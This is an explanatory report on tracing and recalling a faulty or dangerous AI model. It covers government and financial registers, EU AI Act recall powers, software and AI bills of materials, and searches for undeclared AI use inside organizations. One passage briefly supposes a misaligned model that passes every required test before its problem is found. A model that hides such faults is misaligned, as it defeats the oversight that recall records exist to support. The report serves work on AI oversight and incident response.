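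China comes closer to registering models themselves. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes rules that require providers of generative AI that could influence public opinion to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. Such a register can show that a model exists and who is responsible for it, but a recall also depends on knowing who uses it.

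### Suppliers and models in finance

Insurers and banks in the EU keep a more useful record for tracing vendors. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, financial firms keep a register of their contracts for technology services and report on it to their supervisors every year. Each entry names a supplier and a type of service. If the service supports a critical or important function, the firm must also list the subcontractors that the service effectively depends on.

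If the insurer is in the EU and counts claims handling as a critical function, its DORA register could therefore list the model's developer, or the cloud company that hosts the model, below the claims-software vendor. Neither the federal inventory nor the AI Act's database requires anyone to trace the supply chain that far. The register would not give the model's version. It would also omit the colleague's script with the personal API key, because the insurer has no contract for it.

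In guidance from 2011, US regulators told banks to keep a different list, an inventory of their models, including recently retired ones. In banking, a model usually means a statistical method, such as one that estimates whether a borrower will default. On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators replaced that guidance with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which calls an inventory "common industry practice" for models in use or under development. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it.

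A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". A bank could therefore follow the guidance and have a full record of its credit-scoring models but no record of its chatbots. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell notes that the excluded tools are still subject to the general standards for managing risk at banks, and that the regulators plan to request information on how banks use AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article, objects that bankers must meanwhile work out the controls for themselves. The regulators' reason is understandable, but when a model changes quickly, it is also harder to establish afterward which version was in use.

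UK and Canadian supervisors define models more broadly. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) has expected banks that use their own models to calculate capital to keep a model inventory, and its definition includes models whose outputs aren't numbers. Canada's supervisor, OSFI, published a guideline in September 2025 that expressly includes AI and takes effect in May 2027. Both supervisors include models bought from vendors. But a bank can't list an embedded model it doesn't know about, or record the model's version unless the vendor discloses it.

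| Record | What it lists | Exact model version required? | Are embedded models covered? | How often it changes | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal inventory | Use cases | No | Yes, but agencies can report common uses collectively | Yearly | OMB, with audits by GAO |
| EU AI Act database, mostly from December 2027 | High-risk systems, and public authorities' use of them | No | Only as an unnamed part of a system | Sellers keep it up to date | National regulators and the AI Office |
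| EU AI Act documentation for vendors | One general-purpose model | No | It goes to companies that embed the model, but does not list them | Developers keep it up to date | AI Office |
| DORA register | Contracts with technology suppliers | No | The developer or host may appear as a subcontractor | Firms keep it up to date and report yearly | Financial supervisors |
| US bank guidance | Statistical and other traditional models | No | Vendors' models, except generative and agentic AI | No set interval | Supervisors, but it is not enforceable |
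| UK and Canadian bank guidance | Models, including AI | Depends on what the vendor reveals | Yes, if the bank knows about them | Banks keep it up to date | PRA and OSFI |

The federal inventory and the DORA register would at least produce a list of people or suppliers to contact. Someone would then have to ask each one which version they use, and some suppliers would have to ask their own suppliers.

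### Is it worth recording versions?

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous fault in one snapshot of a model, and an agency's inventory lists 40 use cases from that developer. If the inventory records versions, the agency can immediately find the three that use the faulty snapshot. If it doesn't, the agency must quickly choose between switching off all 40, which interrupts 37 sound ones, and leaving all 40 running while it contacts their owners. Switching them off does more harm if the uses are important, and leaving them running does more harm if the fault is severe.

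The main objection is the burden of keeping such records, and OMB's decision to group common uses reflects it. If it's impracticable to write a separate entry for every office that drafts letters with AI, finding out which model snapshot each office uses would be even harder. Vendors may also refuse to say, or may send different requests to different models.

The other objection is that the answer would soon be wrong. If an agency had recorded the snapshot behind OpenAI's chat-latest alias in July 2026, its record would have been wrong within weeks. During a recall, a wrong version could be worse than a blank, because people might trust it and leave the bad model running.

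These objections apply strongly to asking staff to type in a version once a year, but much less to recording the details needed to look it up. For a program that calls a model directly, those details are the exact model name in the code, the account billed for its use, and the company whose servers run the model. A fixed snapshot's name remains correct until someone edits the program. If the name is an alias, the entry can be marked accordingly, and the developer's release notes may show which snapshots it pointed to and when. For an embedded model, it is useful to record a contact at the vendor who has agreed to identify the version within a set time.

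Organizations could also reduce the work by starting with their most important uses. OMB already requires extra information about high-impact uses, including whether there is a fail-safe. Agencies already answer nine questions about these uses, so adding the model's name and a contact would take little extra work. Starting there would leave out ordinary drafting and coding tools, but an agency usually buys those centrally and may have only a few contracts to check.

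### Withdrawal and recall under the AI Act

Records help only if someone has the authority to act on them. Under the AI Act, a withdrawal prevents a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. A recall deals with systems that customers already have, either by returning them to the provider or by "taking out of service or disabling the use of" them. Withdrawing the claims software would stop new sales but leave the insurer's clerks using it. A recall would aim to end their use of it too.

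Four groups can have to act on a high-risk system:

- The company that sells the system must correct, withdraw, disable or recall it as soon as it has reason to think that the system breaks the Act. It must also tell its distributors and, where applicable, the organizations that use the system.
- A distributor that has reason to think the same must correct, withdraw or recall the system, or make sure that another responsible company does.
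- An organization that uses the system must suspend it if it has reason to think that normal use could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the seller or distributor and the regulator.
- A national regulator that finds a violation must require the company responsible to fix, withdraw or recall the system, within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the regulator can restrict, withdraw or recall the system itself.

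A regulator can also demand action on a high-risk system that obeys every rule in the Act but is still dangerous. This matters for misaligned models because a vendor could have completed all the required tests and paperwork before anyone discovered the problem. The regulator can also act when a company fails to register a system, and can have the system recalled if the company does not correct the failure, but it first has to learn that the system exists.

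Much of this is not yet in effect. National regulators' general powers have applied since August 2, 2026, but the duties of companies that sell or use high-risk systems start only in December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, regulators can act on fewer violations, mainly breaches of the Act's bans on certain practices and its rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI.

### The Commission's power over models

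All of those powers concern AI systems. For general-purpose models, the Act separately allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where "necessary and appropriate". Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that intentionally or negligently fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power, including the fines, has applied since August 2, 2026, so it is now the EU's most direct legal route to recalling a model.

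The Commission can first demand documents from the developer and evaluate the model, including through access to its API or source code. A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to a model that appears to pose a concrete risk across the EU. The AI Office may hold talks with the developer before the Commission makes a request. The Commission can make a developer's promises to reduce a systemic risk legally binding.

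The Act defines a recall only for systems, so it is less certain what recalling a model means. The natural reading is that the developer must disable the model for everyone who already has access. But the Commission addresses its request to the developer, who would have to get any cloud hosts to act too. The developer may be unable to comply fully if customers have their own copies of the weights.

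Responsibility for the products built on a model is further divided. Since the 2026 amendments, the AI Office has been the sole supervisor of most systems built by the model's own developer, which would normally include ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. National regulators supervise most other products, including a claims program built on another company's model. A fault in one model could therefore involve the Commission for the model, the AI Office for the developer's own chatbot, and regulators in up to 27 countries for other vendors' products. These regulators must cooperate, but the required records don't give them a shared list of the products that contain the model.

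The AI Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. A recall under the Act would leave those running.

### Who can order a recall in the United States

The US has no general law on recalling AI models, but agencies can regulate some AI through the products that contain it. NHTSA, for example, can order a recall of cars with defective driving software. That power applies to the car, so it wouldn't extend to the same model in an office chatbot.

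In 2026 the government used powers designed for other purposes to remove AI models from use. It had Fable 5 taken offline in June through an export-control directive, and the Pentagon removed Claude through orders to its contractors. These cases show that the government can force a model out of use without a recall law, but they don't provide a standard procedure for tracing the model's users or confirming that they have stopped using it.

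State laws mainly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report safety incidents, as Zhang and colleagues explain. A state could learn quickly from such a report that a model is dangerous and still not know which of its hospitals or insurers use it.

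Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI are before Congress or in draft as of December 2026, and none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the publication Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in when and how the government would intervene:

- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.
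- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Approval alone would not deal with a fault that appears later.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

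The liability rule might improve record-keeping more than its purpose suggests. A developer that has to pay for harm caused by its model has a financial reason to know who is running it and how to reach them quickly when something goes wrong.

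## Software and AI bills of materials

Most of the legal records above do not identify an exact model version, but the software industry already has a way to list components by exact version. A software bill of materials, or SBOM, is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software. Security teams search it when a component turns out to be faulty. An AI BOM extends the list to models, datasets and their origins. If every product came with an accurate and current AI BOM, an organization could do much of the searching in a recall with one database query.

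### How an SBOM helps when a component is faulty

Programmers build most software partly from components that other people wrote, and those components contain further components. The insurer's claims software could easily include hundreds that its maker never chose directly. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, worked with agencies from 13 other countries to write *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which sets out 17 fields for listing these components.

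Nine of the fields describe the list itself, including who made it and when. The other eight describe each component: its name, version, producer, license, identifiers, links to other components, hash, and the method that produced the hash. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents. Changing even one character changes the hash, so two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical.

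When someone finds a flaw in a component, the search has four steps:

1. The component's maker publishes an advisory that gives the component's identifier and the affected versions.
2. Each organization searches its SBOMs for that identifier.
3. The matches form a list of affected products. A further notice from a product's maker can shorten this list, for example if the product contains the component but never runs the faulty part.
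4. The organization installs a fixed version of each remaining product, or stops using it.

CISA wants an SBOM to be complete enough that, if a search for a flawed component finds nothing, the organization can conclude that the flaw does not affect the product.

### The Log4j flaw

The best-known test of this kind of search came in December 2021, with a flaw in Log4j, a free component that Java programs use to keep logs. The flaw let attackers take full control of a computer over the internet. It affected more than 35,000 Java packages, over 8 percent of the main public collection, according to ISACA's *Decoding Log4j Vulnerability Lessons Learned*. An organization could therefore depend on Log4j without having chosen it, much as the insurer depends on the model behind the "Summarize" button.

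The US government asked the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of 15 people from government and business, to investigate. One federal cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours on its response, or about a year of full-time work for 16 people. The Washington Times (2022) reported that such efforts often lasted weeks or months and delayed other important work, including fixes for other flaws.

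Organizations that already knew where they used Log4j responded more effectively, but the Cyber Safety Review Board found few of them, according to ASIS International's *The Long Tail of Log4j*. This is the best evidence that a list made in advance helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the list, because those organizations also had the technical staff and procedures to act on what they knew.

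An SBOM of that time might not have helped much. Tidelift, a software company, wrote in its response to the Board's report that SBOMs described the same fields in different ways, often lacked version numbers and were hard to process automatically. The 2021 US guidance also called for only a product's top-level components, so an SBOM could follow it and still omit a copy of Log4j inside another component. CISA's 2026 edition calls for components at every level.

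After finding the copies, someone still had to update each one. In July 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board forecast that vulnerable copies of Log4j would remain in use for a decade or more (as reported in iTnews' *Log4j vulnerabilities remain 'endemic', says US DHS*). It advised organizations to be ready to deal with them "for years to come".

Switching off a hosted model makes the last step much easier, but finding the programs that use it can be harder. Log4j was a file, so a security team without an SBOM could still scan its computers for it. The only traces of a hosted model in a program that calls it are a name and a web address, and if the program runs on a vendor's servers, the customer cannot scan for those either.

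### What an AI BOM adds

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published the fullest official guidance on AI BOMs in May. It lists about 50 pieces of information in seven groups, covering the AI BOM itself, the system as a whole, its models, its datasets, the infrastructure, security measures and performance. The model group includes an identifier, a version, a producer, a hash and a description of the model's origins. The system group covers how data should be described as it moves between the system's parts, including through the APIs of outside services, so a hosted model would show up there even if the vendor knew little else about it.

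Two formats are in wide use for exchanging these lists. The Linux Foundation maintains SPDX, whose version 3.0 has a special set of fields for AI. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security. They store much the same information under different names:

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX | Use in a recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name and version | name, packageVersion | name, version | Find the bad model version |
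| Supplier | suppliedBy | supplier | Widen the search to everything from one provider |
| Standard identifier | packageUrl | purl | Match entries automatically |
| Hash | verifiedUsing | hashes | Confirm that a file is a copy of the bad weights |
| Parent model | A "descendantOf" link to another entry | pedigree | Find derived models |
| Training data | A "trainedOn" link to a dataset's entry | A separate component of type "data" | Find other models trained on the same bad data |
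| Training method | informationAboutTraining, hyperparameter | Model card section on parameters | Little |
| Limits and risks | limitation, safetyRiskAssessment | Model card section on considerations | Judge how urgent the recall is |

CycloneDX also has a separate entry type for outside services, which includes the web address the program calls. This type suits a hosted model better than one designed for files.

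The G7 guidance makes none of this compulsory. In *Driving AI Transparency*, Friedman and Leiserson (2026), who work at a US think tank, argue that its list of optional fields cannot serve as a minimum, and that some fields, such as "security controls", are too open-ended for different companies to fill in consistently. Without an agreed minimum, customers do not know what to ask vendors for and toolmakers do not know what to build. Friedman and Leiserson recommend starting with a small set of fields that companies can already provide. Such a set would suit a recall well, since a search depends mostly on the first three rows of the table.

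### A recall query on one entry

Suppose the insurer also buys a customer-support tool that drafts replies to emails. The tool calls a hosted model from an invented provider, Example AI. Its vendor supplies this simplified AI BOM entry:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | Support Assistant 3.2 |
| Model producer | Example AI |
| Model name in the program | example-latest (an alias) |
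| Model version | example-2026-08-01 |
| Model hash | Unknown |
| Outside service | api.example.com |
| Date of this list | September 1, 2026 |

On October 15, Example AI points the alias at a new version, example-2026-10-15. On November 20 it announces that the new version is unsafe. The insurer searches its AI BOMs for "example-2026-10-15" and finds nothing, although the support tool has been using that version for five weeks.

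A better query also searches for every alias that has pointed at the bad version. This finds "example-latest". The provider's release notes show when the alias moved, so the insurer can tell that the tool is affected. The query should then collect every other Example AI entry with an unknown version. The insurer can act on the exact and alias matches immediately and ask the vendors about the rest.

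If the August version had been the unsafe one, the first search would have found a match, but the tool would no longer be using that version, so turning it off would be a mistake. The match would still be useful because the insurer might need to review replies the tool had drafted before October 15.

The result depends on the vendor recording both the alias and the date. If the list had given only the August version number, the insurer would have had no reason to suspect the tool. It would have wrongly cleared the tool under CISA's principle that a component missing from the list is missing from the product.

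The provider's notice would also have to give the model's ID as each cloud host spells it, along with every alias that has pointed to the bad version. Otherwise each customer would have to work these out separately.

### How complete are AI BOMs in practice?

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) is the largest measurement so far. They collected records of 2,942,466 public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. They ran a free OWASP tool on these models that reads each model's public page and files and produces an AI BOM in CycloneDX format. The tool scores each AI BOM out of 100 by checking which fields have content, and deducts points if too many important ones are empty.

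The average score was 54.31. The scores were close together, ranging from 46.6 to 68.7, but completeness varied greatly between the parts of the AI BOM:

| Part of the AI BOM | Points available | Average completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Fields that the format requires | 20 | 100% |
| General information, such as purpose and supplier | 20 | 40% |
| Basic details, such as name, version and license | 20 | 82% |
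| Model card information, such as datasets and limitations | 30 | 20% |
| Links to outside sources | 10 | 68% |

For a recall, these results are better than the average score suggests. Every AI BOM had a name, a version and a standard identifier. The gaps were mainly in information that helps people decide whether to use a model. Only 39 percent named a dataset, 17 percent described technical limitations and 10 percent had a safety-risk assessment.

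But a completed field may still be wrong or useless. Nearly all of the 97,940 AI BOMs had a description, but only 211 had more than placeholder text. The study did not check whether the version numbers were right. The fields it reports do not include a hash of the weights or the name of a parent model, so the results do not show how easily someone could find models derived from a bad one.

The study also does not measure how many publishers write AI BOMs, because the researchers generated all of them. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. Seven model card fields, including intended use and ethical considerations, were empty in every AI BOM, which would be surprising if the tool were good at finding this information. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's methods may affect which fields appear. Their sample also excludes models that companies offer only through an API, the kind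 the insurer's vendors are most likely to use.

### Tools for writing and checking AI BOMs

People are unlikely to fill in these lists by hand for long. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory tried it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models, which their laboratory's AI platform used. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that many answers relied on the publisher's statements, which nobody could verify, and that the work was unsustainable at scale. Several newer tools try to solve one or both problems.

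AIBoMGen records a model's origins while it is being trained. A developer submits the data and settings to a training platform, which runs the job, hashes the inputs and the finished model, and signs the resulting AI BOM. The developer can't run other code on the platform, so the record is hard to falsify. In a test on one computer, Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026, *AIBoMGen*) found that producing the AI BOM took about 0.4 seconds, whether training had taken 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

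Their evidence on security is weaker because it is mainly their own analysis of possible attacks. They concede that harmful data in a valid format would get through and that a stolen signing key would defeat the system. The prototype also supports only certain small training tasks in one programming framework. In a recall, the system would mainly provide a trustworthy hash of the original weights, but it does not record where anyone uses the model afterward.

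AIGen is for companies that already have the information for an AI BOM, but scattered across several systems. It collects settings and test results from MLflow, a program for tracking models, and has a language model write the descriptive fields from code and documentation. It then produces an AI BOM in SPDX 3.0 format. In *AIGen*, Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues (2026) ran the tool on eight open-source projects and rated 59 percent of the 124 fields it produced as perfect and another 32 percent as good.

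The fields copied directly from tracking systems were consistently perfect, but the text generated by the language model was sometimes made up. An invented version number could make a recall miss the model, which is more serious than a plausible but invented limitation. Tools like AIGen should therefore copy names, versions and hashes from records and never have a language model write them. The evaluation was small, and the tool's developers did the rating themselves.

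TAIBOM is a design in which developers sign separate claims about the training data, code, weights and finished system, and each claim points to the ones it depends on. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, someone could follow these links to the weights trained on it and then to the systems that use those weights. This would be very useful for finding derived models, provided that the developer of each one had signed its claims.

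*TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) compares the features of its design with those of SPDX, CycloneDX and model cards in four situations, including tampering and poisoned data, but does not measure how well the design works. It also leaves for future work how to withdraw a signed claim once a component turns out to be bad. Until someone solves that, a system could still present valid signatures for a model that its provider has recalled.

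### Where the lists fall short

The hash, the most reliable field in an ordinary SBOM, is of little use for a hosted model. Calculating it requires the model file, and the provider and its hosts keep the weights on their own servers. CISA and the G7 group tell the author of a list to enter "unknown" in this case. A provider could publish the hash, but customers would have no file to compare it with. They would have to trust the model's name or try to identify the version from its behavior.

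Even when people have the weights, a hash finds only exact copies. Nathanson and colleagues tested a system that checks hashes before it loads a model, and it rejected a file in which they had changed a single byte. Such a check is a good defense against tampering, but it can't help a recall find compressed or fine-tuned copies of a bad model, because their hashes differ from the original's even if the copies behave almost the same way. To find those copies, the searcher needs the parent-model field, which whoever made the copy must have filled in honestly.

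Aliases cause a different problem because the usual rule for updating a list doesn't cover them. CISA expects a new SBOM whenever a producer releases a new version of its software. When a provider points an alias to a different model, the vendor's software doesn't change, so no new list is due. The example above would have gone wrong even if the vendor had followed the rule.

One answer is to record what a program does while it runs. In *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance*, Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026) argue that AI BOMs must track changing elements, such as API calls made during use. They built a system that monitors a program as it loads its components, and tested it on a cancer-prediction task in a simulated secure research environment. But their format identifies a model by the hash of its file, so it would need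 another field to identify a hosted model, such as the model ID in the provider's response. The system also has to run where the program runs, which for the claims software means on the vendor's servers.

The vendor may not share its list either. It might not want competitors to know which model it uses, or customers to know how cheap that model is. CISA lets the author of a list withhold information, but asks them to mark it as withheld instead of unknown and to give customers a way to ask about security details. An EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, requires makers of many digital products to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, but this doesn't help customers who can't see it. Friedman and Leiserson think buyers will have to press vendors for AI BOMs through contracts and government purchasing rules.

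Even willing vendors find it harder to share lists for online services. Some services change so often that CISA worries a new list for every change could overwhelm both vendor and customer. It suggests that vendors could provide current lists through an API. For a recall, this would be better than a file sent once a year, because on the day of the announcement the insurer could check which model each vendor was using.

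Better formats and tools won't help with a program that nobody has declared. The insurer's employee with the personal API key had no reason to write an AI BOM for the script, and a vendor can't list a model it doesn't know its supplier has added. AI BOMs therefore help least with the models that are hardest to find in a recall.

### Is a partial list still worth having?

Supporters of SBOMs accept that the lists will be incomplete but argue that they still shorten the search. Suppose the insurer uses 200 software products and has AI BOMs for 120 of them. A query finds the bad model in 15. The insurer can start work on those 15 immediately, put aside the other 105, and contact the makers of the remaining 80. Without the lists, it would have to contact the makers of all 200.

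Organizations that knew where they used Log4j did better, which supports this argument. CISA also states that SBOMs significantly improve response times, though it gives no figures. They very likely help at least somewhat, because the insurer can use even an entry with no version number to see which vendor to call.

Setting aside the 105 products is safe only if their AI BOMs list every model and are up to date. If a tenth of them contain the bad model but don't list it, the insurer will leave it running in 10 or 11 products that it believes it has checked. A partial list is much better evidence that a product contains a model than that it doesn't. The insurer could reduce the risk by asking each vendor to state whether its list is complete, and by checking the most important products even when the query finds nothing.

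## Searching an organization for unrecorded model use

To find undeclared model use, a team collects the traces it leaves, such as log entries, charges on bills and API keys in files, and asks someone who can explain each one.

It makes sense to start with records that the organization already has, then scan code and computers, and finally ask the staff.

| Search | What goes in | What comes out | Routes it catches | What it misses | Privacy cost |
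|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-gateway and proxy logs | Records of requests that pass through the organization's own servers | The program or user, the address and the time | Programs connected to the gateway; chatbots and scripts on the office network | Traffic that goes around these servers; downloaded models | Moderate, or high if the logs contain prompts |
| DNS and outbound traffic | Look-ups of web addresses, and connections to them | The device, the provider's address and the time | Chatbots, scripts and agents on the office network | Private phones, unfamiliar resellers, downloaded models | Moderate: the records show when each person uses AI |
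| Cloud audit logs | Records of activity in the organization's cloud accounts | The account, the time and the type of call | Models that staff call through an existing cloud account | Cloud accounts that nobody has listed; models on ordinary rented servers | Low, unless the logs contain prompts |
| Invoices and expense claims | Payment records | The supplier, the amount and who paid | Paid accounts and API keys | Free plans, and anything staff pay for without claiming it | Low |
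| Code and stored secrets | Program files, finished software and stored keys | The file, the provider and often the model name | Scripts, leaked keys and downloaded models | Code on private computers; whether a program still runs | Low, but a scan can expose an employee's own key |
| Sign-in and app-consent records | Permissions that staff have given to apps | The person, the app and what it can reach | Tools that staff joined with a work identity; note-takers connected to company data | Personal accounts | Moderate: the records show which apps each person uses |
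| Software on staff devices | Programs, settings files and live connections | The user, the device and the tool | Agents, desktop apps and downloaded models | Private devices and short-lived scripts | High: repeated scans build up a timeline of someone's work |
| Amnesties and surveys | Answers from staff | What people use, and why | Any route that staff know about | Models that staff don't notice; people who stay silent | Low if answers are voluntary |

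No single search gives the team all the information it needs. Orca Security, which sells tools for scanning cloud accounts, recommends merging the results into one list and giving each system a named owner and the date it was last used. In a recall, the team can call the owner and use the date to help determine whether the system is still running.

### Network logs

Some organizations send their programs' model calls through a model gateway, their own server that holds the API keys and forwards each request to the provider. The gateway's log is the best place to start because it can show which program made a call and which model name it requested. But the log covers only programs connected to the gateway, so it misses the insurance employee's script, which calls the provider directly with a personal API key.

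The script's traffic may still appear in the log of a web proxy, a server through which office computers reach the internet. Tools that search these logs compare each address with a catalog of known services. Microsoft's catalog has more than 31,000 cloud apps, and by default its tool can't discover an app outside the catalog. An administrator can add an app by hand but must first know that it exists.

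A program that goes around the proxy normally still has to look up the provider's address in DNS, which translates names such as api.openai.com into numeric addresses. A team can search its DNS logs for the names of providers and resellers to find which devices looked them up. The logs don't show which program made the look-up, so an approved program and an unapproved script on the same laptop look alike. Look-ups from a laptop at home may never reach the employer's DNS servers.

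The connections are harder to interpret without DNS records. Canale and Soulis explain that many AI services share IP addresses with unrelated websites, and that a newer standard, Encrypted Client Hello, hides the website's name when a connection opens.

Researchers can learn more from the size and timing of encrypted packets. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) used 176 such measurements to tell apart the traffic of 10 downloaded models, but the same traffic also gave clues to the kind of prompt. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes how an observer could identify the AI agents a person uses and then infer sensitive facts about that person. An employer that searched for a bad model this way would learn far more about its staff than it needed to.

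Even ordinary logs can surprise employees. The founder of Pivot Creative Media noticed in the network logs that someone was testing Claude without approval. According to Deel, the employee did not know the company could see this, and the company explained its monitoring to staff only afterward.

### Cloud accounts and spending

When an engineer calls a model on Amazon Bedrock through the employer's account, AWS's audit log records the call by default, according to AWS's *Monitor Amazon Bedrock API calls using CloudTrail*. A separate log can store the full text of requests and responses, but AWS's *Monitor model invocation using CloudWatch Logs and Amazon S3* states that it is off by default and doesn't capture calls made through some of Bedrock's interfaces. A recall team mainly needs to know that a call took place, so it can start with the audit log, without reading people's prompts.

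Google's cloud can also record individual model calls (Google Cloud's *Enable Data Access audit logs*), but these logs are off by default (Google's *Audit logging for Firebase AI Logic*), so an empty log may only mean that nobody turned logging on. Turning it on during a recall won't recover earlier calls, which matter when the provider discovers a fault months late.

The team also needs a complete list of the organization's cloud accounts, including those that engineers opened for experiments. Orca points out that a model running on an ordinary rented server looks like any other computing work, including on the bill.

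The finance department can meanwhile search invoices and expense claims for the names of providers and resellers. This often turns up the name of a person or department responsible for the account, which network logs lack.

### Code, keys and app permissions

A code scan looks for providers' web addresses, model names, API keys and the standard software packages for calling models. JFrog's *How to Detect and Eliminate Shadow AI in 5 Steps* describes two kinds of scan that the company sells, one that checks source code for signs of calls to AI services and one that checks finished software for models and AI packages. A team needs both, because the process that builds a program can download a model that isn't in the source code. Another component can also include a package for calling models that the programmer didn't choose.

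Keys can be in many places besides the program itself. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) lists configuration files, test scripts, documentation and logs. A carefully written program may have no key in its files because it fetches the key from a vault, a protected store for passwords and keys. The team should therefore also search the names of vault entries.

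A match shows that a program can call a model, but the program may be abandoned or its key may no longer work. If the key belongs to an employee's private account, the employer has to ask the employee to withdraw it.

Sign-in records contain the OAuth grants that staff give to tools, even from a private home network, where no company log would show the connection. According to Microsoft documentation quoted by Orca, all users can by default approve apps that request only permissions that don't need an administrator's approval. If the employer instead requires an administrator to approve each app, the queue of requests also serves as a running list of new tools.

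### Software on staff devices

Security software on a work computer can find tools that never appear in network logs, including downloaded models. A preview feature in Microsoft Defender searches enrolled Windows devices for 23 agents and coding tools listed in Microsoft's documentation. It creates one entry for each combination of user, device and agent, so an employee who runs Claude Code in 15 project folders on one device has a single entry. In a recall, that entry would be enough to find the employee, who would then have to explain what each project does.

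Homemade agents aren't on any such list. Canale and Soulis wrote a free program, Agent Detector, that tries to find these too by inspecting a Windows computer every hour. Its main rule looks for a program that both connects to a known AI service and runs commands on the computer. Either sign alone is weak evidence of an agent, because simple chat programs also connect to AI services, and many programming tools run commands while they download files.

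Agent Detector doesn't record prompts or the values of keys, but Canale and Soulis acknowledge that its hourly results form a timeline of when each person works with an agent. Under EU data-protection law, an employer needs a legal basis for such scans. Consent rarely provides one because employees are seldom free to refuse, so private employers typically rely on their legitimate interest in securing their systems. French law also requires an employer to tell staff about a monitoring system before using it and, if there are at least 50 employees, to consult the works council. A recall leaves little time for these steps, so an organization that expects to need device scans should complete them in advance.

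### Amnesties and surveys

Some uses are almost impossible to find without help from the person responsible. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports on a survey in which some employees said they used personal devices to conceal AI use from their employer. An amnesty gives people a period in which they can report such use without punishment. The team can also learn from these reports what a tool is for, which is hard to work out from a log.

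The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends against blaming staff for using unapproved technology. Its *Shadow IT* (2023) warns that if an organization punishes someone for this, colleagues will be reluctant to report their own use. In 2026 the NCSC gave similar advice about AI, urging organizations to encourage open communication and find out why staff use unapproved tools (ITPro's *'You cannot manage what you do not know'*).

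Even if an organization promises not to punish people, some may not report their model use because they are embarrassed by it. In a field experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), online workers competing for contract extensions relied on AI less when a human-resources evaluator could see them doing so. They feared that relying on it would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment.

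The best evidence on how much people conceal their AI use comes from students. In a survey described in the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use*, about 60 percent said they used AI, but respondents estimated that about 90 percent of their peers did. The researchers attribute the gap to shame, though KQED notes that students may also overestimate their peers' use.

A list experiment avoids part of this problem by asking indirectly. One group receives a few harmless statements, and another receives the same statements plus the sensitive one. People report only how many are true of them, and the difference between the groups' averages gives the share for whom the sensitive statement is true. Nguyen and Goto, in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, used this method with Vietnamese undergraduates and found almost three times as much cheating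 with AI as direct questions did. Cheating is more shameful than using an unapproved chatbot, so the gap between the two methods may be smaller at work. An employer also needs to know who uses unapproved AI in order to stop a bad model, and a list experiment measures only how many people do.

Many people don't answer surveys. In *Product Manager Practices for Delegating Work to Generative AI* (2025), 17 percent of the product managers invited completed the survey. But of those 885 people, 731 let the researchers look at records of their AI use. An employer could ask for the same permission and check a sample of the answers against those records.

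Surveys also miss AI that runs unseen in the background. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), which uses a large European survey of workers, acknowledges this limit.

### Why internal searches miss a vendor's calls

When the insurance clerk clicks "Summarize", the insurer's logs can record the encrypted connection to the vendor. The vendor's server then calls the model over a second connection, which it opens from its own data center.

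That second connection never crosses the insurer's network, so a better scanner would not find it. The insurer's DNS records contain only the look-up of the vendor's address, and the vendor holds the code, the API key and the bill for the call. A scan of the clerk's computer would find a browser with the claims software open.

There are exceptions. If the vendor's software runs on the insurer's servers and calls the model from there, the call does cross the insurer's network. Some products ask the customer to supply an API key, so the use appears on the customer's account with the provider.

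In all other cases, the insurer has to ask the vendor. Merritt Baer of Enkrypt AI told VentureBeat that AI vendors should be able to say which models they rely on, where those models run and what they would fall back on. Baer advised asking before a crisis, because customers have less leverage once a provider has cut off access. A vendor that doesn't know the answers can run all the searches in the table on its own systems.

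### How well the searches work

Very few published tests measure how well these methods find AI use. Canale and Soulis knew of no earlier academic study that compared ways of detecting agents on the same set of cases. Their test is the most useful so far, although they ran it on a single laptop.

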